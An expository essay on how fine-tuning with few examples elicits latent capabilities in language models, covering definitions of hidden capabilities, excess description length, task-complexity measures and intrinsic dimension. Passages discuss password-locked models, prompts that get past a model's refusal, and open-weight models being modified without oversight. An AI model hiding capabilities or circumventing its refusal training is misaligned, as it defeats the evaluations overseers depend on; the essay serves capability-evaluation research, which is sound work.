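# How fine-tuning on a few examples unlocks latent capabilities, and what this means for worst-case risk

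## What fine-tuning does and what it means for a capability to be latent

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a small, chosen set of examples. Companies use it to specialize a general model for tasks such as sorting bank customers' queries or flagging reports of drug side effects. The model often improves far more than so few examples seem able to explain. The usual explanation is that the model already had most of the ability and the training brought it out. Researchers call such an ability latent.

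Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured the effect of fine-tuning on 30 specialised tasks, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta. In one task, called Circa, the model reads short exchanges in which somebody answers a question indirectly, and picks the label for what each reply means. For example, a person asked about going out tonight might reply that they would rather go to bed. Before any training on the task, Llama labelled 11% of the replies correctly. After fine-tuning, its best score was 91%, one point below the human level that Je and Raffel took as the ceiling. On puzzles about events in time order, the same model went from 25% to 100%.

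Those are peak scores, which don't show how early the improvement came. Je and Raffel had 800 training examples for the time puzzles and allowed up to 5,000 for most other tasks. Their learning curves show that on the tasks that improved fastest, which include both of these, accuracy rose almost at once, with as few as 50 examples.

Some of that gain may reflect learning the answer format, because the scoring required the model's answer to match the correct label exactly. A model that understood the reply but wrote "probably not" where the label was "no" would have scored zero. Other tasks improved much more slowly, some barely at all until the training set passed a certain size, and a task's starting score was a poor predictor of its speed of improvement. On ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky questions about whether one statement follows from another, the best fine-tuned score was 74%, compared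 with a human level of 92%.

### Weights, training and prompts

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of them. The model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and change the weights.

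The weights start out random. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the developer adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text so that the model gives more probability to whichever token came next. The next token of a physics solution depends on the physics, so a model that predicts such text well has to learn some of its subject matter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies as evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this phase.

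Prompting does not change a model's weights. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, which may be only a question or may also include instructions or a few solved examples. A better prompt can improve the answer a great deal, but the next user still starts from the same model.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights. Its training set consists of demonstrations, each one a task $x$ together with a good answer $y$ that is $T$ tokens long. For each demonstration the training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the model finds the good answer improbable:

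$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_w(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $P_w$ is the probability that the model with weights $w$ gives to the next token of the good answer, after the task and the part of the answer that comes before. If that probability is 0.01, the token adds about 4.6 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. The program then works out the gradient $\nabla L(w)$, which records for every weight how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and it moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

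$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Practical training programs use refined versions of this rule. Je and Raffel used a learning rate of 0.00001, averaged the gradient over 32 examples per step and took at most 500 steps. With only 50 demonstrations, such a run can use each one many times. Since the model uses the same weights for every answer, a step that makes one good answer more probable also shifts its answers to questions outside the training set.

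Reinforcement learning replaces demonstrations with a way to score the model's attempts. In a simple version, the developer samples many answers from the model, scores them, fine-tunes the model on the best ones and repeats. This works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, because if every attempt scores zero, there are no good answers to train on.

Either kind of training can adjust all the weights or only a small addition to them. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves each original table of weights $W$ fixed, adds to it the product of two thin tables, $BA$, and trains only those two. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 64 has about 524,000 numbers, about 3% as many. This saves memory, but Je and Raffel trained all the weights for their main results because adapters can perform noticeably worse than full fine-tuning.

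### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

So far "the model already had the ability" has been a loose way of talking. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, make it more precise, because their experiments depend on models whose hidden abilities are known in advance. They call their account informal and say that they know of no rigorous one. It has three parts:

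- A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task.
- A model *possesses* a capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, which means a prompt that does not itself effectively provide the capability.
- A capability is *hidden* from somebody if such a prompt exists and that person does not know it.

Whether an ability is hidden therefore depends on the person as well as the model. A user who stumbled on the right wording can know about an ability that the model's developer has not found.

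Under this definition of "possesses", a tester can show that a model has an ability with one good prompt, but to show that it lacks one, the tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists two related open problems, which are how to prove a capability absent without testing the model on every possible input, and how to tell whether a model fails because it lacks an ability or because nobody invoked the ability correctly.

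Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their definition covers only what people could exploit through an API, which lets them send prompts to a model running on somebody else's computers. It leaves out capabilities that no prompt reveals but that fine-tuning could easily bring out. People who have the weights, or whom the provider allows to fine-tune the model, can exploit those too, so the capabilities within someone's reach depend on their access to the model.

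An older definition covers both sets. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, or fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, can make the model perform it. Other techniques also count if they draw on capabilities "latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities".

This definition has two weaknesses. It is circular, because the closing proviso uses the word "latent" to explain what makes a capability latent. The condition "much less data than pretraining" also rules out very little. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, so a complete university course would count as a small amount of data. If a model were fine-tuned on such a course in a subject absent from its pretraining data, few people would say that the course had only revealed a capability the model already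 had.

From here on, a latent capability is one that a model does not show by default but does show after a reasonable prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. As with prompts, the training examples must not themselves supply the ability. If a model fine-tuned on fifty translated words can then correctly translate thousands of others, it cannot have learned those other words from the fifty examples.

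### Hard cases

Greenblatt and colleagues explain what counts as a reasonable prompt using the example of translating single French words into English. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't contain a French-English dictionary, because the model would then only have to look words up. Similarly, a model trained on the whole dictionary often enough to repeat it has learned the vocabulary from that training, so its translations don't show what it knew before.

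Even an arbitrary fact, which nobody can work out by reasoning, may be partly latent in a model before fine-tuning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed models as they learned to match medical terms with their identifiers in a reference catalogue, and related the speed of learning to what the pretrained model already knew. The study suggests, somewhat speculatively, that where a model already has a weak link between a term and its identifier, fine-tuning may adjust existing probabilities rather than discover the link from scratch. If so, a fact can be too weakly encoded to show up in an answer but strongly enough encoded to speed up learning.

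A model that is right once in a hundred tries shows no ability on a question with four options, where guessing does much better. The same success rate is strong evidence of ability on a task that calls for a fifty-line program, because random text would practically never contain a working program. It also matters how the successes are spread across problems. If the model has a 1% chance on every problem and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - 0.99^n$, or 63% for a hundred attempts and 95% for three hundred. A user who can check answers automatically, for instance by running the program against tests, can keep trying until one works, but a user who cannot check them won't know which program works. If the model instead solves one problem in a hundred every time and never solves the rest, more attempts do not help.

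A model that succeeds only occasionally does not exhibit the capability, because exhibiting it requires good responses across the whole task. If the successes are spread over all the problems, they are decent evidence that the capability is latent, and they give reinforcement learning successful responses to reward. If they all come from the same few problems, the model may just have seen those problems before.

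A model may also have every component skill but never have combined them. The Codex paper describes a test set that chains 13 simple text operations, such as converting text to lower case or reversing the order of its words, into longer tasks. A model might handle each operation and still fail at a chain of five. If an instruction to go one step at a time fixes the problem, the model already had the longer skill, because the instruction contains none of the answers. If the model needs a few worked chains and can then manage chains it has not seen, the skill was latent. If it needs new examples for every combination, it had only the parts, and training taught it the combinations. The Codex paper reasons that a model that can solve a problem must have the skills the problem requires, but having those skills does not guarantee that a model can combine them.

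A model that can do something but refuses is easier to classify. By the definitions above, it has the capability if some prompt gets past the refusal without containing the answer. Such a prompt counts as reasonable in this technical sense, even if the request is objectionable. This case is hard to recognise from the refusal alone, because a model may give the same polite refusal to a question it could answer expertly and to one it would get badly wrong.

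Finally, an untrained network has random weights, and with enough data someone could train it to do almost anything. If a capability counted as latent whenever a network could learn it, almost every capability would be latent in every network, and the word would be useless. Requiring that a few examples be enough solves this for a network with random weights, since fifty examples will not teach it to translate French. This requirement works less well for a network that has already learned something.

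In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small networks on 10,000 single-digit sums, holding back every problem in which zero was one of the terms or the whole answer. The character 0 appeared only inside larger results such as 10. The networks failed when tested on problems with zero, even if they had first learned English from a large body of text with mathematical symbols filtered out. The failure was specific to zero, since the networks handled other digits that were held back in a similar way. After training on tens or hundreds of examples that did contain zero, the networks improved substantially, and those with language pretraining needed about half as many examples as those without.

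Although these networks needed only a few examples to use zero, it seems more natural to say that they learned something new than that the ability was latent. Their arithmetic training had never contained zero as a quantity, and they could not use it until they were shown how. They seem to have learned it quickly because it was close to arithmetic they already knew. The networks are tiny by current standards (the larger had 124 million weights), so the numbers may not carry over to bigger models. But whatever the model's size, needing only a few examples is evidence that an ability was latent, not proof. A better test would be how much of the ability had to come from the data, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes to measure in bits.

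### Why an ability stays out of sight

When a model has an ability but doesn't show it when asked, the most mundane reason is format. The model may know the answer but express it in a form that the test, or the program that uses the output, does not accept. Je and Raffel note that one thing fine-tuning does is reinforce the required form of the response. A few demonstrations can do that quickly, since they all share one format.

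A second reason is that pretraining rewards likely continuations, and the likely continuation of a text is often mediocre. The Codex paper demonstrates this with 158 programming tasks, each preceded by three solved examples. In one condition the examples were correct, and in another they contained subtle bugs of a kind common in public code. Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples, so it was evidently able to write better programs than it did. The gap grew with model size. An explicit instruction to write correct code narrowed the gap slightly but did not close it. Even with no examples in the prompt, the programs were significantly worse than the model's best.

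The paper argues that confusion over the strange prompts is unlikely to explain much, because the training data contained plenty of poor code and buggy prompts should have looked familiar. Codex dates from 2021, and current assistants go through considerable further training that pushes them towards good answers. However, the tendency also appears outside code. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

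Unreliability also hides abilities. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a tester who samples one answer per question will usually record a failure. Refusal is another reason an ability may not show, but unlike the others, developers introduce it deliberately. Refusal training teaches a model when not to answer, and it can leave intact the knowledge that the model would have used to answer.

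*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) sums up a line of recent research by saying that pretrained models have already learned strong capabilities for practical tasks, and that later training "does not add much". This claim fits the indirect answers and the time puzzles. It fits less well with the tasks on which Je and Raffel's model needed thousands of examples or never reached human level, and it does not fit zero at all. Even where the claim holds, it doesn't explain why fifty examples are enough to change what Llama can do on a task, when the model has eight billion weights and was pretrained on trillions of tokens.

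The other question is who can modify the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch how people use its model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, people can modify the model in any way, use it without oversight and spread copies that nobody can recall. From a refusal or a poor score, the developer can learn how the released version behaves, but may not learn what an attacker could make from it with a few examples and some computing time.

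## Telling elicitation from teaching by counting information

Accuracy cannot show whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it. Suppose two models each get 25% on four-option questions, the score expected from guessing. One can solve the problems but misunderstands what it is being asked to do, and the other does not know how to solve them. After enough training, both get 95%, so their scores are identical before and after training even though only the first model had the ability all along.

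The number of training examples is a better clue, because the first model should need far fewer. But examples are a poor unit of measurement, because one may contain a single letter and another a two-page solution, and a developer may train on a thousand when three would have been enough. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues count bits instead. Excess description length (EDL) is the amount of information that a model absorbs from the answers in its training set and that helps it predict the answers to new questions.

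### From losses to bits

The loss used in supervised fine-tuning already measures information. If a model gives the correct answer probability $p$, the *surprise* of that answer is $-\log_2 p$ bits. An answer with probability one half has a surprise of 1 bit, one with probability one quarter has 2 bits, and one with probability 1 has none. Surprise is the same as the loss, except that it uses a base-2 logarithm and sums over the answer's tokens instead of averaging.

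Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that surprise can also be measured as the length of a message. A code built from the model's probabilities, with shorter codewords for likelier answers, needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to send an answer of probability $p$. Donoway and colleagues explain their measure with a story about two people who use such a code.

Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have the same one. Sending him the new weights could take billions of bits. Bob already has a copy of the original model and all the training questions, but not the answers, and they have agreed on every detail of the training procedure. So Alice only has to send the answers, which she can compress because Bob's copy already predicts them to some extent.

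Alice encodes the first answer using the original model's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his copy. Both then train their copies on that example, which keeps the two models identical. Alice encodes the second answer with the slightly better model, and they repeat this until Bob has every answer. If Alice trained on the data several more times, Bob can do the same without receiving anything more from her, so only the first encounter with each answer adds to the length of the message.

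The length of Alice's whole message is therefore the sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it. Part of that message is no use for new questions. If some of the labels are mistakes or matters of taste, even a fully trained model will go on being surprised by labels of that kind. To estimate this part, Donoway and colleagues measure the final model's average loss on fresh examples, $L_{\text{test}}$, and subtract it once for each of the $n$ training examples:

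$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 P_{w_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $w_{i-1}$ stands for the weights after training on the first $i-1$ examples, and $w_0$ for the original weights. Anyone with the training log and a test set can calculate the result. An earlier measure, surplus description length, instead subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could achieve, which people rarely know.

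### Same start, same finish, different EDL

Take a model that starts with a loss of 2 bits per answer, as if it were guessing among four options, and ends at 0.2 bits, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 87%. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

In the first case, the ability is latent and the developer trains on ten examples. Alice uses 2.0 bits to encode the first answer, 0.4 for the second, and 0.2 for each of the remaining eight, so her message is 4.0 bits long. Encoding ten new answers with the final model would take 0.2 bits each, or 2.0 bits in all. EDL is the difference between these two totals, 2.0 bits.

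In the second case, the model has to learn the skill, and its loss falls in a straight line from 2.0 to 0.2 bits over a thousand examples. The loss averages 1.1 bits per example, so the message is 1,100 bits long. Subtracting 200 bits for what the final model still cannot predict leaves an EDL of about 900 bits. Both models improved by 1.8 bits per answer, but the second absorbed 450 times as much information.

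EDL also changes differently with training set size in the two cases. The table shows what EDL would be if training had stopped earlier or gone on longer, assuming the loss on new questions at each point equals the loss on the next training example.

| Training examples | Elicited: total EDL | Elicited: EDL per example | Taught: total EDL | Taught: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 bits | 0.2 | 0.09 bits | 0.009 |
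| 100 | 2 bits | 0.02 | 9 bits | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2 bits | 0.002 | 900 bits | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 2 bits | 0.001 | 900 bits | 0.45 |

When the ability is latent, the first couple of examples supply all the information, so EDL per example only falls. When the model is learning the skill, EDL per example rises for as long as the learning lasts, then falls once further examples are redundant. Donoway and colleagues treat the first pattern as the signature of elicitation and the second as the signature of teaching.

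A low EDL points to elicitation only if the model has also improved a lot. After ten examples (top row), the model learning from scratch has an even lower EDL than the other model, because it has hardly learned anything.

### How much one example can settle

Fine-tuning on one example sometimes changes a model's behaviour across a whole task. To see how so little data could do this, imagine an idealized learner that has $m = 1{,}024$ candidate behaviours, considers them equally likely, and knows how each would answer every question. It sees one correct answer and discards every candidate that would have answered differently. If $c$ candidates survive, the learner had given that answer a probability of $c/m$, so its surprise was $\log_2(m/c)$ bits. Its uncertainty about which candidate is right falls from $\log_2 m$ to $\log_2 c$ bits, a drop of $\log_2(m/c)$, so the uncertainty removed always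 equals the surprise of the answer.

Picking one behaviour out of 1,024 takes $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. A long written answer can supply all ten if each candidate behaviour would produce a different answer. The label of a four-option question supplies at most 2 bits on average, so the learner needs at least five such labels on average. In the ideal case, each label cuts the candidates to a quarter, from 1,024 to 256, 64, 16, 4 and then 1.

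Donoway and colleagues illustrate a latent choice with the question "What is 2 + 2?" Correct responses include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A pretrained model can produce all three and lacks only information about which kind the user wants. A single example of another sum answered with a number would supply that information.

This partly explains why fifty examples could do so much for Llama in Je and Raffel's experiments. Fifty labels with four options each can carry up to 100 bits, enough to pick out one behaviour among about $10^{30}$. That is plenty for selecting a behaviour already in the model's repertoire, but very little for teaching a skill that consists of many separate facts. For example, choosing a French word's translation from 1,024 English words takes 10 bits, so a vocabulary of 5,000 words takes 50,000 bits. Fifty translated words supply only 500 of those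 bits, so a model that can then translate the rest must already have had nearly all of the other 49,500.

Real networks are less efficient than the idealized learner. They do not keep a list of candidate behaviours, and a small gradient step does not discard every behaviour that the last example ruled out. The calculation therefore gives the minimum number of examples, and training may take many more.

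Donoway and colleagues make a stronger claim about single examples in their Proposition 5.2, but it does not hold as stated. They assume that exactly one of $m$ hypotheses fits the observed answer, and that the hypotheses are spread evenly over the $k$ possible answers, with $m/k$ hypotheses predicting each. They conclude that the example contributes $\log k$ bits to EDL while improving generalization by $\log m$ bits. With a yes-or-no label and 1,024 hypotheses, 1 bit of data would then provide 10 bits of knowledge. But the two assumptions together require $m/k = 1$, so $m = k$ and the two amounts are equal.

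Without the second assumption, a label with $k$ options can occasionally provide more than $\log_2 k$ bits, but never on average. Suppose 1,023 of the hypotheses predict "no" and one predicts "yes". A "yes" would identify the right hypothesis and provide 10 bits, even though the label has only two options. But the learner expects a "yes" only once in 1,024 times, and a "no" eliminates just one hypothesis. Averaged over both outcomes, the label provides about 0.011 bits.

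The paper has a related slip in a later discussion, where it allows the information shared between a label and the hypothesis to exceed the label's entropy (its average surprise). Shared information can never exceed that entropy. A footnote to the same discussion correctly states that a model cannot extract more information from a training set than the set contains.

The practical point about elicitation still holds after this correction, because a tiny amount of information can raise accuracy on thousands of questions. For example, a 1-bit label may be enough to select the right one of two behaviours, which the model will then use on every new question.

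### Random labels, separate facts and answer formats

Donoway and colleagues also work through several simplified models of learning. These models illustrate what EDL counts and are not meant to describe real networks.

Suppose first that somebody labels a thousand questions by rolling a four-sided die. Alice needs 2 bits to send each label, because the earlier examples don't help predict it, so her message is 2,000 bits long. The final model's expected loss on a new roll is also 2 bits, so she subtracts 2,000 bits, and EDL is zero. The model may have memorized the training set, but EDL doesn't count this because it doesn't help predict new rolls. If memorizing makes the model overconfident about new questions, its test loss rises above 2 bits and EDL can become negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero on average if no training step increases the expected loss on new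 examples, a condition that overtraining violates.

EDL for arbitrary facts depends on what the test set contains. If a model memorizes the catalogue numbers of a thousand medical terms, EDL counts those facts in full when the test covers the same terms. It is about zero when the test covers only other terms and the numbers follow no pattern. The choice of test questions also matters when an ability applies only to rare inputs. A rule that saves 2 bits on 1% of questions lowers the average loss by 0.02 bits, so a large gain on one specialised topic can be almost invisible on a broad test set.

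To model skills made up of many separate pieces, the paper borrows a classic puzzle in probability, which asks how many cereal boxes a person must open to collect every coupon when each box holds a random one. Here the coupons are $K$ facts. Each training example shows one at random, and knowing a fact saves $\Delta$ bits whenever it comes up. After $n$ examples the expected total is approximately

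$$\mathrm{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

With 100 facts worth 2 bits each, ten examples give an EDL of about 0.9 bits, a hundred give 53, and a thousand give almost the full 200. Early in training, almost every answer is new to the model, so the message is long, but the final model would also predict most new answers poorly, so the subtraction cancels nearly all of that length. Later, the final model knows most of the facts, so the subtraction cancels less and the bits used to learn them remain in the EDL. EDL per example peaks at about 179 examples, when the model has seen about 83 of the 100 facts.

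According to the main text, the acceleration occurs near the point where the learner has seen every fact, which for 100 facts takes about 519 examples on average. But under the paper's own formula, EDL grows fastest earlier, at 100 examples (one per fact), and has nearly stopped growing by 519. The overall shape is still a rise followed by a fall.

Answer formats complicate the measure. If every answer in the training set begins with "The answer is", a model that has never seen this phrasing will predict it poorly for a few examples and then predict it well. Those few examples add absorbed information unrelated to the skill being tested. The paper is inconsistent about how this affects EDL per example. In the main text, EDL per example may fall at first and rise later, but in an appendix calculation it rises from the start. Both can be right at different scales. EDL per example rises while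 the model is still learning the format, which may take only a handful of examples, and then falls as that early information is averaged over more examples. It can rise again later if the model also has to learn the skill.

If the smallest training set already covers the format, an experimenter would see only the fall and could mistake the start of teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or getting the model used to the format beforehand.

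### Experiments on real models

Donoway also ran the experiments for a companion paper, *Bits That Count*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The tasks covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. According to the preview in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, the models included Llama 3 (one to eight billion weights), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B.

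Across these models, EDL per token showed both signatures, falling steadily as the training set grew in elicitation and rising at first in teaching. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of the model's best performance. When the experimenters randomly shuffled the labels as a control, EDL dropped almost to zero, as it should if it measures learnable structure rather than the amount of training.

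Those results still leave some doubt about causes. Outsiders cannot fully inspect what went into the pretraining of models such as Llama, so it is hard to verify independently whether a model had a given ability before fine-tuning. If an experimenter classifies tasks by how quickly models learn them, the finding that models learn the "elicited" tasks with less information is circular.

One experiment avoids this problem by controlling what the model knows. Before measuring EDL on a target task, the experimenters taught the model a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. The target task stayed the same, but the information thresholds dropped by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the curve of EDL against training set size changed from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape. This is the best evidence in the two papers that EDL depends on what a model already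 knows, and not just on how difficult a task is. The model still had to absorb the information needed for the skill, but it did so during the preparation, before the measurement began.

The experimenters also found that low-rank adapters start to perform worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. For the adapter in the previous section, which has 524,000 trainable parameters, that would be about 5,000 to 52,000 bits for elicitation and more than 524,000 bits for teaching.

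Donoway and colleagues suggest that the limit is lower for elicitation because an elicited task reaches its best performance after the model has absorbed only a little information. If so, the threshold is low because there was little left to learn, not because the adapter was full. This fits the report in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits per weight, about 40 to 400 times the elicitation threshold. However, memorized bits and generalizable bits are different things, and Donoway and colleagues say that the theoretical basis for the thresholds is still open.

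### The shortest program that does the job

Another group measured the same distinction differently, starting from an earlier idea called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed in LIMA (2023) that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that the later training that turns it into an assistant mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. Their main evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to train a pretrained model to follow instructions well.

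Other researchers have since supported the hypothesis by training very few parameters, or by finding prompts that make a pretrained model behave like an assistant without further training. Critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. If the abilities were already there, they argued, the model should reach its best performance quickly. The two sides were partly arguing about different claims, because the original statement of the hypothesis does not define "knowledge" or "capabilities" or say how much training would count as superficial.

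Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ on } T \ge \delta\}$$

Without a pretrained model, even the shortest program that scores 90% on school mathematics would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. $C(T_\delta \mid w)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use a model with weights $w$, not counting the size of the model itself. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is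 that many tasks are complex by themselves but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers build programs that work and measure their length. Each is a Python script, and standard software libraries don't count towards its length. One kind contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them, another contains the weights of a trained adapter, and a third contains a compressed prompt. This data usually takes up most of the program. Measuring program length puts evidence about small datasets, small adapters and good prompts on the same scale.

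The first kind of program closely resembles Alice's message, because it uses the model to decompress the training data. But it has to stand alone, so it must contain the questions as well as the answers, whereas Bob already has the questions. The program's length also includes every bit of the answers, while EDL subtracts the part that stays unpredictable, so one cannot compare the two measures directly, although both are in bits. A program with a thousand training examples could be many kilobytes long even if the EDL of its labels were 2 bits.

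Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning, machine translation and instruction following on three open models: SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights, and Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion. Programs as short as 151 kilobytes adapted the models to perform strongly on some of the tasks. By comparison, a 7-billion-weight model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

They then compared SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo3 at three stages: with random weights, after pretraining, and after post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Strong performance first became possible after pretraining, but reaching the pretrained models' best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same performance.

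This partly settles the argument about LIMA. The short programs would not work without something that pretraining supplies, as the hypothesis predicts. The critics are also right that a pretrained model can need a great deal of additional information to reach top performance. A one-gigabyte program is a sizeable fraction of the size of a 14-gigabyte model and could contain a lot of new knowledge. Post-training can make the model's best score much easier to reach without changing it much.

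The short programs are firmer evidence than the long ones. A working 151-kilobyte program shows that the task's complexity given that model is at most 151 kilobytes, but when the best program anybody has found is a gigabyte long, a much shorter one may still exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measure only the length of the finished program, not the effort of finding it, so a short prompt that took weeks of computing to find counts the same as an equally short one that somebody typed at the first attempt.

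### How sharp the line is

EDL has a similar weakness because its value depends on the training procedure as well as the model. Suppose a lower learning rate spread the improvement in the first worked case over a hundred examples, with the loss falling linearly from 2.0 to 0.2. EDL would be 90 bits instead of 2, for the same model and latent ability.

Training in batches has a comparable effect. Je and Raffel processed 32 examples before each change to the weights, so their model would have predicted the first 32 answers before learning from any of them. If the loss per answer started at 2 bits and finished at 0.2, that first batch alone would give an EDL of 57.6 bits, even if one example contained everything the model needed. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence on the training procedure meaningful, because some procedures extract information more efficiently than others. They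 advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks, but someone who wants to know whether an ability was latent would need to look for an efficient procedure. The definition also covers only supervised fine-tuning, and extending it to reinforcement learning would take further work.

No single number of bits separates eliciting from teaching. In the worked cases, 2 bits and 900 bits are easy to classify, but a real task could fall anywhere between them. Related training can move a task along this scale. It cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100 in the multiplication experiment, and in Zeng and colleagues' experiments with zero, learning English first roughly halved the number of examples needed. A model with some relevant preparation may already have some of the information and need only the rest from the new examples.

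The idealized learner suggests why there may be no natural boundary between elicitation and teaching. If it gives the right behaviour a starting probability of 1 in 1,024, the total surprise of the answers it sees is at most 10 bits, however many there are. If the starting probability is $2^{-900}$, the limit is 900 bits. The kind of learning is the same in both cases, and only the starting probability differs. On this picture, an ability is more latent when pretraining has made the right behaviour more probable.

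A low EDL combined with a large improvement is therefore good evidence that an ability was already present and easy to elicit, as long as the test set did not just repeat the training answers. A high EDL is weaker evidence that the ability was absent, because a better training procedure or choice of examples might have needed far fewer bits.

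## Why a small change to the weights is enough

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, but training can often get most of the same improvement by adjusting far fewer numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed this for the language models of the time by confining training to a few directions. Instead of the model's $D$ weights, they trained a list $v$ of only $d$ numbers:

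$$w = w_0 + Pv$$

Here $w_0$ is the pretrained weights, and $P$ is a fixed random matrix that converts the $d$ numbers in $v$ into a change to all $D$ weights. The numbers in $v$ start at zero, so training starts from the pretrained model. Training can change all the weights, but only along combinations of $d$ directions chosen without regard to the task.

The *intrinsic dimension* of a task for a given model is the smallest $d$ that works well enough, which Aghajanyan and his co-authors defined as reaching 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed about 200 numbers to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing and about 800 to do the same for two questions. The smaller and older BERT-Base needed about 1,600 and 8,000 for these tasks.

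Random directions can work because a task rarely requires one exact setting of the weights. Suppose a toy model has a thousand weights and does well whenever they add up to 10. Almost any direction changes the sum, so training can reach 10 by going far enough along a single random direction, and the intrinsic dimension is 1. With 200 separate requirements of this kind, training would need about 200 directions. Measured intrinsic dimensions are upper limits, because fewer directions might be enough if they were chosen well instead of at random.

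The 90% threshold is more lenient than it sounds. On a yes-or-no task with equally common answers, guessing scores 50%. If full fine-tuning scores 90%, the threshold is 81%, and reaching it requires only about 78% of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

To see where the low dimension comes from, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension fell as pretraining went on, even though pretraining never used the datasets for those tasks. It stayed higher for hard tasks, such as answering the deliberately tricky ANLI questions, than for easier ones, such as telling positive Yelp reviews from negative ones. Larger models also tended to have lower dimensions, but the models compared were existing ones that differed in more than size.

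*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, used a stricter test. The researchers trained only a randomly chosen set of weights and measured how much this closed the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The pattern held across model families and sizes, including reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

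A logistic curve, which is shaped like an S, fits the relation. If the curve runs over the logarithm of the number of trained weights $N$, the recovered share of the gap is

$$R(N) = \frac{1}{1 + (N_{50}/N)^k}$$

where $N_{50}$ is the number of weights that closes half the gap and $k$ sets the steepness. Take an invented case in which 100 weights close 50% of the gap and 10,000 close 95%. Then 1,000 weights close about 81%, so the last 14 points take ten times as many weights. These numbers are upper limits too, because another choice of weights might do better than a random one.

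### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method they call TinyLoRA. A standard mathematical decomposition, $W \approx U\Sigma V^\top$, describes a table of weights by the input patterns it responds to most strongly ($V$), how strongly it responds to each ($\Sigma$) and what output each produces ($U$). TinyLoRA leaves all of these fixed and only changes how the patterns mix:

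$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U\Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

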